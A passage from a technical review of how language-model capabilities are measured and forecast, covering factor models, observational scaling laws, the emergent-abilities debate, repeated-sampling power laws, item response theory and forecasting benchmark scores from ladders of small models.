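In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 29 models and 27 tasks. Three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance. All three correlated with the logarithm of model size, at 0.70, 0.49 and 0.51 respectively. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with higher reasoning ability and lower language-modelling ability.

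The statistical fit was poor, with one common index at 0.70 when researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected this with so few models, and a Bayesian analysis intended to handle small samples better produced similar groups of tasks. The factors' names are also open to question. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ, a test of social bias, both loaded more strongly on the "reasoning" factor than the mathematics problems did. Burnell and colleagues suggest that these tests also require reasoning. But the factor correlated with instruction tuning at 0.44, so it may partly reflect how developers tuned the models.

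Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) connected latent abilities to compute in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They took 77 base models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that share a training recipe, such as Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B. They extracted principal components from the models' scores on eight benchmarks. Principal components are weighted combinations of scores chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%.

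Their model assumes that, within a family f,

ability = θ_f · log(compute) + ν_f,

and that an S-shaped curve turns abilities into a score on a new task. Families share the same abilities but differ in how efficiently they turn compute into them. For the first component, ten times as much compute added 0.52 in the Llama-2 family and 0.13 in OPT, an older family from the same company. The lines fit closely, with R² above 0.9 in every family shown, where 1 is a perfect fit. But a family often has only three to five models, and a straight line can fit three points well by chance.

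The shared scale makes it possible to convert training compute in one family to its equivalent in another. According to the fitted lines for the first component, an OPT model trained with 10²³ FLOPs has about the same general ability as a Llama-2 model trained with 3 × 10²². Ruan and colleagues use a version of this conversion that covers all three components to plot models from different families on one axis.

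When one component accounts for so much of the variation, a single number can summarise a model fairly well. Epoch AI publishes one such number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the simple assessor, but relates a model's ability to its score on a whole benchmark rather than its success on a single item. Because the benchmarks have some models in common, the index can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose the steepness s is 1 for every benchmark, and an old model scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one. A new model scores 88% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. The new model's ability is then 2 units higher, and the old model should score about 12% on the hard test.

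The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. The index also does not show where a model is strong, since a model that is good at mathematics and weak at following instructions can receive the same score as one with the opposite profile.

### Size and data may affect skills differently

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, kept several skills and separated the two parts of compute. For a family's skill they use

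skill = family effect + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ log N · log D.

Families share the same slopes and differ only in the family effect, so one model from a new family is enough to place the whole family on the curve. Sharing slopes assumes that every recipe gains equally from a given increase in size or data, which conflicts with the different slopes that Ruan and colleagues found for Llama-2 and OPT.

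Maia Polo and colleagues fitted this to 12 benchmarks and named three skills: reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning, which depended strongly on the mathematics benchmarks, rose mainly with model size and only slightly with training tokens. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* applies the same skill equation to 285 models, adds a statistical theory of the errors, and ties each of four skills to a benchmark chosen in advance. There, mathematical skill depended more on tokens (a slope of 0.77) than on size (0.43). The two papers share several authors and much of their data. Their results therefore probably differ because of how they define the skills and which models they include, and neither result is a safe guide to what a developer should do.

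The framework's recommendations show the problem. For a budget of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, its best model for mathematics has 70 million parameters and 9.5 trillion training tokens, or about 136,000 tokens per parameter. Its best model for common sense has 4.5 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, or about 34 per parameter. Both are at the edge of the range the analysis allowed.

The framework recommends extreme model shapes, with very unbalanced amounts of size and data, because of the form of its equation. Each skill rises in a straight line with log N and log D, apart from a usually small interaction term, so the calculation puts as much compute as possible into whichever input has the steeper slope. In the Chinchilla formula, each doubling of size reduces loss by less than the one before, so at some point adding data reduces it more. Researchers can test for such a balance by training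 a ladder of models with different shapes at the same compute. Few public models have the extreme shapes that the framework recommends, because developers don't normally build them.

### Mistaking size for ability

Kearns argues that both kinds of latent-ability model leave something out. Factor models leave out the size of the language model. If size explains half the variation in each of two test scores, and nothing else links them, the scores will correlate at 0.5 across all language models but not at all among those of the same size. Fitting a factor model would yield a shared ability, even though size alone produces the correlation.

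Observational scaling laws account for compute but use principal components, which have no error term for individual benchmarks. If many models score lower on one benchmark because of its answer format, the components can include that effect as if it were part of an ability. Ruan and colleagues discard the smaller components, which removes some noise but can also remove a real skill that only one benchmark measures.

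Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" that includes both parts. Each ability depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and each benchmark score depends on the abilities and an error specific to that benchmark. Kearns first transforms the scores to account for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between ability and accuracy. The data come from a public leaderboard of 4,395 models tested on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles.

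An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a dominant factor. However, a factor model that used the transformed scores but not size produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

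The plain factor model with transformed scores reproduced the correlations between tests more closely than the structured model did, but the structured model did better on AIC and BIC, which weigh how probable a model makes the data against how many constants it has.

The second comparison tested prediction. Kearns left out one task group at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to scores on the missing group, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components, and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did best on 12 of the 19 groups, but its average advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that advantage came from a single group, in which the task is to work out when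 a person could have visited a place. The test gives good evidence that abilities predict scores better than size does, but little evidence that the structured model measures those abilities better than principal components do.

The objection to factor models is right in principle, but model size cannot explain everything the scores have in common. In Kearns's analysis, size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores on individual task groups. After Kearns removed its estimated effect, the average correlation between groups fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect a general ability, and some may come from the amount and quality of training text, which the analysis did not include. For example, two models with seven billion parameters can differ greatly if one is newer and has trained on ten times as much data.

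A close relation to scale is less of a problem for an index such as Epoch's, which summarises overall performance, because larger models tend to perform better. The relation becomes a problem when researchers give a factor a specific name, such as "reasoning", and treat a rise in it as evidence about reasoning in particular.

### Related models and missing models

Statistical formulas usually treat models as independent, but many public models are closely related. Of Burnell and colleagues' 29 models, nine came from OpenAI, eight from Cohere and four from AI21. Five of the OpenAI models were tuned versions of GPT-3 models that were also in the sample. For the correlation of 0.70 between comprehension and size, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.85 if all 29 models are independent. If the sample contained only as much information as ten independent models, the interval would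 be 0.13 to 0.92.

A larger table does not necessarily solve this. Anyone can fine-tune an open model and submit the result to a leaderboard, so thousands of entries may be versions of a few dozen original models. Kearns describes an earlier analysis in which Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from a leaderboard, reducing 3,862 to 591. Kearns removed only models with incomplete results, so many close copies of the same model could remain in the data.

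The family effects in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* address part of the problem by allowing models in the same family to perform better or worse than expected together. But the 285 models belong to 170 families, fewer than two per family on average, and the analysis treats a base model and its tuned version as separate, independent families. When testing predictions for a large model, the researchers left out versions derived from it; otherwise, a forecast for Llama 3 70B could succeed simply by copying its tuned version's score.

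Public tables also lack the models that developers chose not to release. Suppose a company trains ten large models and publishes only the two that score well. Outsiders will then overestimate what the company's training recipe usually achieves at that size. Collecting more public data cannot correct this, because the unsuccessful models never appear in it.

Researchers can reduce the confounding by comparing models that differ in fewer ways. Maia Polo and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions, which have the same size and original training, and found a large gain in instruction following in every family they plotted. This is better evidence about tuning than a correlation across unrelated models. To study the effect of data quality in the same way, researchers could compare two ladders of models with the same architecture and range of sizes, each trained on a different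 collection of text.

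## How single answers add up to scores and curves

Each point on a scaling curve averages a model's answers to hundreds or thousands of items, and each answer may consist of many tokens. Because of this averaging, the curve can be smooth even when individual items switch abruptly from wrong to right. It can also rise suddenly when the underlying improvement is gradual.

### From tokens to exact matches

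Suppose a benchmark counts an answer as correct only if all five of its tokens are correct, and a model has the same chance p of getting each token right. The exact-match score is then p⁵.

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

All three columns describe the same outputs. At each step, accuracy per token rises by 20 points and the number of wrong tokens falls by exactly one, but the exact-match score rises by 14 points and then by 42. With 20 tokens per answer, the exact-match score rises much more unevenly, from 0.0001% to 0.08% and then to 12%.

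A small test can make the start of the curve look flat. A model with 20% accuracy per token has an expected exact-match score of 0.032% on five-token answers, which is 0.16 correct answers on a test of 500 items. About 85% of the time it will score zero, as would a model that gets almost every token wrong.

Multiple-choice accuracy also has a threshold, because an item usually counts as correct only if the right option has the highest probability. Suppose the most probable wrong option stays at 30% while the right one rises from 20% to 25%, 29% and 31% in successively larger models. Only the largest model gets the item right. Average accuracy over many items rises smoothly if they cross the threshold at different model sizes, but jumps if many cross at about the same size.

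### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example is a set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks. The scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOPs. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 10²³ FLOPs.

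Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, later beat chance without a major change to either. Failure at one scale was therefore weak evidence that this kind of model could not do the task.

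Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. They kept the models' outputs fixed and replaced accuracy with token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or change to reach the right answer. Performance then improved smoothly. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing the metric.

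Scores on three-digit addition show how much the choice of metric can matter. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each answer needs three digits and the model is equally likely to get each one right, its accuracy per digit is 22%, 43% and 93%. The second model is about twice as large as the first, and the third is 13 times as large as the second. Per tenfold increase in size, accuracy per digit rises by 64 percentage points between the first two models and 44 between the last two, so the improvement doesn't accelerate. This is only an illustration, because a language model may write several digits as one token.

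Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument when they found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answers was already improving at model sizes where the scores were still near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because it did not predict where the scores would start to rise, and because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where partial credit is not an issue. The multiple-choice threshold partly explains the jumps on classification tasks. Multiple-choice scores are still harder to predict than exact-match scores, because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, whereas extrapolating accuracy per token is enough to calculate an exact-match score.

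In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) reject the claim that emergence disappears under better metrics. They still see discontinuities in several tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. They also question the criterion that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to count emergent abilities, which required the range of scores to be 100 times the median difference between scores. If six models of increasing size score 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 60, the median difference between neighbours is 1 and the range is 60, so the curve would not qualify, although most people would call it a jump.

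Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. A small model trained on a lot of text can have the same loss as a larger one trained on less, so loss puts both on one scale. They redefined an emergent ability as one that appears only in models with a loss below some threshold. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to such a threshold. The same was true under two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score.

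They also argue that some smooth metrics improve for the wrong reason. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. Consider questions with four options, where each option is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. The second score is better, but neither model uses the question, and both are right 25% of the time. Similarly, the probability of the correct option's text can rise because the model gets better at predicting text of that kind, even if it can't tell the correct option from the others.

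A loss threshold describes where performance improves but doesn't explain why. The threshold also depends on the text and tokens used to measure the loss, so a threshold from one training recipe may not apply to another.

### Successes and failures across random seeds

Most scaling curves show one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of the same small transformer from different random seeds and found that at some sizes the copies split into two groups.

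The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies at each size. The smallest models all failed. At larger sizes, some copies did well and others badly, with few in between, and the share of successes grew gradually with size. Suppose that successful copies score 90% and failed ones 5%:

| Model size | Share of copies that succeed | Average score | Most common result |
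|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% and 90% equally |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points at every step. A researcher who trains one model per size will probably see a jump from 5% to 90% somewhere in the middle, and no single model scores near 47.5%.

The copies still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in each answer, so this split does not come from the exact-match metric. However, successful copies appeared suddenly as the models grew, at three layers in the tests that varied depth and at two attention heads per layer in the tests that varied width. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. The most common result jumped only at larger sizes, so a curve based on single runs would have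 overestimated the size a model needs.

Training a large language model from scratch dozens of times was not feasible, so one experiment used 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each copy had its last attention layer and output layer reset to random values, and was then trained further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With the same mixture, all copies of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around or above that level. A score near zero means that the model did not produce a valid answer, so the experiment mainly tests whether models learn the multiple-choice format rather than what they know. Loss on the MMLU questions also split into groups, but loss on the training text did not.

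In a test of grammar, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler one based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the two rules, three-layer models scored around 70%. Six-layer models were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they always applied the word-order rule.

Nobody knows how much of this applies to the largest models, because developers don't train them hundreds of times. There is no obvious reason why the effect of chance would disappear in larger models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could affect a network as much as choosing all its initial weights again.

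### Smooth metrics and changes of mechanism

Even if a better metric turns a jump into a smooth curve, the model may still have changed how it solves the task. Suppose a model first answers 100 addition problems by guessing from similar sums, which works 40% of the time, and later by working through the digits, which works 90% of the time. If ten problems switch to the new method each time the model doubles in size, the score rises by 5 points per doubling, in a straight line from 40% to 90%, although each problem switches abruptly. If both methods were equally accurate, the switch would not change the score. The score can also rise steeply without a change of method, as in the five-token example.

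*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in losses on single examples and in internal representations during training, but leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a genuine reorganisation. The threshold of one metric is unlikely to make several measures jump together. But word length and vocabulary are properties of the output, so they can't show which internal parts changed. Researchers need evidence about components for that, as they have for induction heads, which form suddenly during training.

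Krakauer and colleagues argue that a jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. In their account, drawn from physics, a system has an emergent property when one can predict its behaviour from a new and simpler description, without the details of its parts. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes a liquid by its pressure and total mass and leaves out the position of each molecule. A system can meet this definition without any sudden change. Conversely, a computer program may fail until someone adds its last control loop and then work perfectly, but that would not count as emergence.

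Krakauer and colleagues also object to comparing these jumps with physical phase transitions, such as freezing. Temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model can mean a huge collection of related texts, a huge number of interacting parameters, or both. They would reserve "emergent" for abilities that depend on a compact internal representation. A possible example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found an internal representation of the board in it, without any increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this case, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and because they see only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves.

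Havlík argues that neural networks have genuinely emergent abilities, partly because an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network and not to any one part. That would not satisfy Krakauer and colleagues, for whom emergence requires a simpler description, since an ability can be spread over millions of weights without having one.

Krakauer and colleagues' definition is useful for asking what a network has learned, but less so for a developer deciding what to test before releasing a larger model. A dangerous skill that appears without warning is a problem whether or not it involves a compact representation. Wei and colleagues' definition addresses that problem, but we can't determine from their evidence about scores what happened inside the models.

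### Repeated sampling

Averages can also mislead when the model stays the same and only the number of attempts grows. If a model has a chance p of solving an item in one attempt, its chance of solving the item at least once in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The chance of failing every time, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls exponentially with k. Yet across whole benchmarks, Brown and colleagues (2024) had found that the average success rate follows a power law,

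−log(average pass@k) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ,

which improves much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. The beginnings of the explanation are visible in a benchmark with only two items, one that the model solves in 50% of attempts and one that it solves in 1%:

| Attempts | Easier item | Harder item | Average |
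|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 54.7% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63.4% | 81.7% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Ten attempts are nearly always enough to solve the easier item, so almost all the later improvement comes from the harder one. But two items can't produce a lasting power law, because once only the harder item is left, the average failure rate also falls exponentially. The slow improvement can continue only if there are always harder items that the model has not yet solved.

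Suppose instead that the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1),

or 9.1% after 10 attempts, 1.0% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts failures by about a factor of ten, which is a power law with b = 1. (When failures are rare, −log of the success rate is almost equal to the failure rate.)

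Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues prove that the average failure rate after k attempts falls as a power law with exponent b if the density of items with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it is. This is because after k attempts the model has probably solved most items with success rates well above 1/k. The items below 1/k remain, and their share of the benchmark is proportional to k⁻ᵇ. If b is 0.5, there are many very hard items, and cutting the failure rate by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many attempts.

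In existing data from Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems, and from attempts to get several leading models to comply with 159 harmful requests, failures on single items fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average failure rate followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate on the harmful requests fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded at least once on this model within the available attempts, so the data lacked the very hard items that produce a power law.

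The explanation also suggests a way to forecast the curve with less compute. A researcher can estimate the distribution of single-attempt success rates and calculate the curve from it, instead of extending the observed curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error by about a factor of ten. But the forecast depends on the items that are hardest to measure. With 1,000 samples, an item with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 will almost always look the same as an impossible one. The method counts the items with no successes and assumes a particular shape for the distribution among them. If 5% of the items are truly impossible, the average can never exceed 95%, and the power law must eventually stop holding.

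### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The repeated-sampling analysis treats each model's success rate on each item as a separate number. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, derives all these numbers from a few properties of the models and the items. A model has an ability a. An item has a difficulty z and a discrimination s, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. In a common version of the theory,

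P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(a − z))).

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding on an item when its ability equals the item's difficulty. The curve is the same as in the simple ADeLe assessor, except that difficulty is estimated from many models' answers.

A benchmark score is the average of the item curves. For three items with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 and a discrimination of 1, the chances of success are:

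| Ability | Item at −2 | Item at 0 | Item at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | 5% |
| −2 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 21% |
| 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 79% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 95% |

Between abilities of −2 and 2, the chance of success on the middle item rises by 76 points, but the score rises by only 58, because success on each item rises fastest at a different ability. With a discrimination of 5, each item would switch from almost certain failure to almost certain success over a short range of ability, and the score would rise in steps, with plateaus near 33% and 67%. A few hundred such items with evenly spaced difficulties would produce an almost straight line.

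### Item Response Scaling Laws

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, add training compute C to this picture. They found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute,

a = m · log C + c,

where m and c depend on the training recipe. Putting this ability into every item curve and averaging the results gives the predicted score. The traditional approach predicts loss from compute and then uses a single S-shaped curve to convert loss into a benchmark score. Item curves allow the shape of the score to follow from the mix of questions.

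Truong and colleagues' main study used 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks and 6,612 checkpoints from models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of data. They estimated each question's properties from models trained on five of the mixtures. For models trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from only 50 questions per benchmark.

A small number of questions can be enough because the method chooses them to suit the model. For right-or-wrong answers, an item provides information equal to s²P(1 − P), where s is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of success. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. At a discrimination of 1, an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability provides 0.25 units of information, and fifty of these give a standard error of 0.28.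 An item that is 4 units too easy provides only 0.018, and fifty of those give a standard error of 1.06. Truong and colleagues also gained information by using the probability that a model gave to the correct option instead of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

They describe this as a 99.9% reduction in questions, which corresponds to using 50 out of 37,682. Fifty questions on each of ten benchmarks make 500, a reduction of 98.7%. Neither figure includes the large set of answers from other models needed to estimate the questions' properties.

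Truong and colleagues tested the forecasts by extrapolating from smaller models and checking how often the method correctly predicted which of two data mixtures would produce the better model with 1 billion parameters. The method outperformed the alternatives on four benchmarks, including the commonsense tests CommonsenseQA and PIQA. On MMLU and the two ARC science tests, it matched the traditional method when both used the probability of the correct option. They found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which they attribute to questions that are too similar to one another. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on the harder ARC test. However, a test with questions of similar difficulty can still be informative for models at that level, so weak discrimination is probably also a cause.

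The method can also predict scores on questions a model has never answered. Truong and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the easier half of a benchmark and used it to predict the curve for the harder half. They also used the easier ARC test to predict the curve for the harder one, and abilities estimated separately on the two tests correlated at 0.99. The method still needs other models' answers to estimate the properties of each question, so it can't forecast scores on an entirely new benchmark.

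A smaller experiment applied the method to repeated sampling, with 12 models, 120 questions and up to 2,500 attempts per question. The method gave more accurate curves than direct calculation from the same limited number of attempts. However, Truong and colleagues removed questions with extremely low success rates because these could not distinguish between models. Those questions determine whether the average follows a power law at large numbers of attempts, so the experiment provides little evidence about that part of the curve.

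### Do items keep their order?

The simplest version of item response theory gives every item the same discrimination, so an item that is easier than another for one model must be easier for all models. Allowing discrimination to vary relaxes this constraint. For example, suppose one item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and another has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. A model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering the first correctly and a 12% chance on the second. For a model with an ability of 2, the chances are 73% and 88%, so the second item is now the easier one. The same items must still be hard for any two models with the same ability. As long as discrimination is positive, higher ability must also raise the chance of a correct answer on every item, which doesn't hold for items on which larger models do worse.

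Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) test the order in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the simplest version to estimate item difficulties in six datasets from the answers of more than 4,000 models per dataset. They then sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty and tested Qwen3 models, which were not used in the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. This is good evidence that the broad order carries over to new models, but weaker evidence about single items. A group from the largest dataset contains about 1,200 questions, and many pairs within a group could change places without affecting its average.

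The order of difficulty also differs from what people would expect. Difficulty for models correlated with the number of reasoning steps at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on the competition problems in MATH. Most other human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little relation to difficulty for models. A researcher therefore can't safely replace the estimated difficulties with a teacher's judgement.

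When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on one difficulty group, the gains were largest on neighbouring groups and shrank with distance. Performance on distant groups sometimes fell below its level before training. If fine-tuning had only raised a single ability, performance should have improved on easy and hard items alike, so one number per model cannot represent everything that fine-tuning changed.

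Large differences in method between models are another likely cause of reversals. GPT-4, for example, counted 30 letters far more reliably than 29, so item difficulties estimated from models like it would put those two items in the wrong order for a model that counts letter by letter. Researchers can look for reversals by sampling each model many times on the same pair of items. With 100 attempts per item, success rates of 60% and 40% differ by about 2.9 standard errors, so a reversal from 60–40 in one model to 40–60 in another is unlikely to be noise. If researchers test thousands of pairs, some will reverse that strongly by chance, so they need to retest any reversed pairs with new samples.

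## Forecasting task scores from smaller models

Developers would like to know how a large model will score before they pay to train it. A forecast from smaller models is also a cross-level check, because researchers can test it against the finished model's scores. The loss law predicts only loss, so researchers also need a link from loss to graded answers.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) forecasts the task scores of two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The forecasts are based on a "ladder" of 16 smaller models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train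 the two target models.

The first step predicts the "task loss", which is the model's surprise at the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte. It has the same form as the loss law, with constants fitted separately for each benchmark:

task loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The second step turns task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(task loss − L₀))) + b.

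Since k is negative, accuracy falls as loss rises. It approaches a + b at very low loss and b at very high loss, and L₀ is the loss at the midpoint. Bhagia and colleagues fitted this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, because small models may never get near the top of the curve.

For both targets, the forecasts were within 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. In these tests, the model's answer is the option whose text has the lowest loss. Large models are more often given all the options in the prompt and asked to answer with a letter, but models with fewer than several billion parameters can't do this, so the ladder is much less useful for forecasting scores in that format.

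An error in the first step can grow or shrink in the second. Suppose that a is 0.75, b is 0.25, k is −8 and L₀ is 0.8, and that the first step always predicts a loss 5% too high:

| True loss | Predicted loss | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 1.365 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 62.5% | 56.6% | 5.9 |
| 0.40 | 0.42 | 97.1% | 96.6% | 0.5 |

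A 0.01 change in loss shifts accuracy by about 1.5 points in the middle of the curve but by almost nothing at either end. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to errors in predicted loss when the target model's score falls in the middle of the benchmark's range, which is also where the benchmark separates models best.

Once the target model has been trained, researchers can find out which step failed by putting its true loss into the second formula. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the loss Bhagia and colleagues predicted was off by 13.3%. Their final accuracy forecast was off by 9.4% of the true value, but by only 4.5% when they used the true loss, so much of the error came from the first step. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that they left out of their eight main tasks, the predicted loss was off by 11.4%, and the accuracy forecast was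 off by 4.3% even with the true loss. Yet the full forecast was off by only 1.8%, because the two errors partly cancelled.

Bhagia and colleagues also found a warning sign of forecasting error that a developer can measure before training the large model. Across ten benchmarks, they recorded how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of one of the largest ladder models. The size of the fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter target. Ten benchmarks are few for estimating a correlation, but the result is plausible because a curve fitted to noisy points will be less accurate.

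### How often the trend is regular

Benchmarks with a smooth trend may be the exception. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmarks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models of several sizes, trained on several collections of text. ("Downstream" tasks are the ones people want a model for, as opposed to predicting text.) The trend was regular on 18 benchmarks (39%), meaning that accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

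The 39% figure depends partly on the choice of a straight line. Lourie and colleagues count a benchmark as irregular if a sigmoid fits it better than a straight line, but Bhagia and colleagues use a sigmoid in their second step. This helps somewhat, though a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate when all the small models are on its flat lower part. Gadre and colleagues had also forecast the average error over 17 tasks, which can follow a regular trend even when many of the individual tasks do not.

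To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers need to measure loss on a common validation text, and the choice of text can change the conclusion. When loss was measured on web text, models trained on the collections C4 and RedPajama followed the same curve of HellaSwag score against loss. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code, so models trained on it predict code well without being any better at HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the validation text changed which collection looked better.

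Details of the test matter too. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of a second project that used some of the same training collections and ten of the same benchmarks. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one project but changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer options. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the second project only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues left Social IQa out of their analysis because one version of the testing software contained wrong answer labels, which no scaling formula could have corrected for.

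Holding the training text fixed removes some of these problems. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer if the training text stays the same. But Lourie and colleagues found irregular trends even when both the training and validation text were fixed. They analysed only two projects, which may share biases, and they allow that better methods could make such forecasts reliable.

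### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that a developer with a fixed recipe can skip the loss altogether. The group, at Apple, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, accuracy on 12 benchmarks followed

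−log Q = A/C^α,

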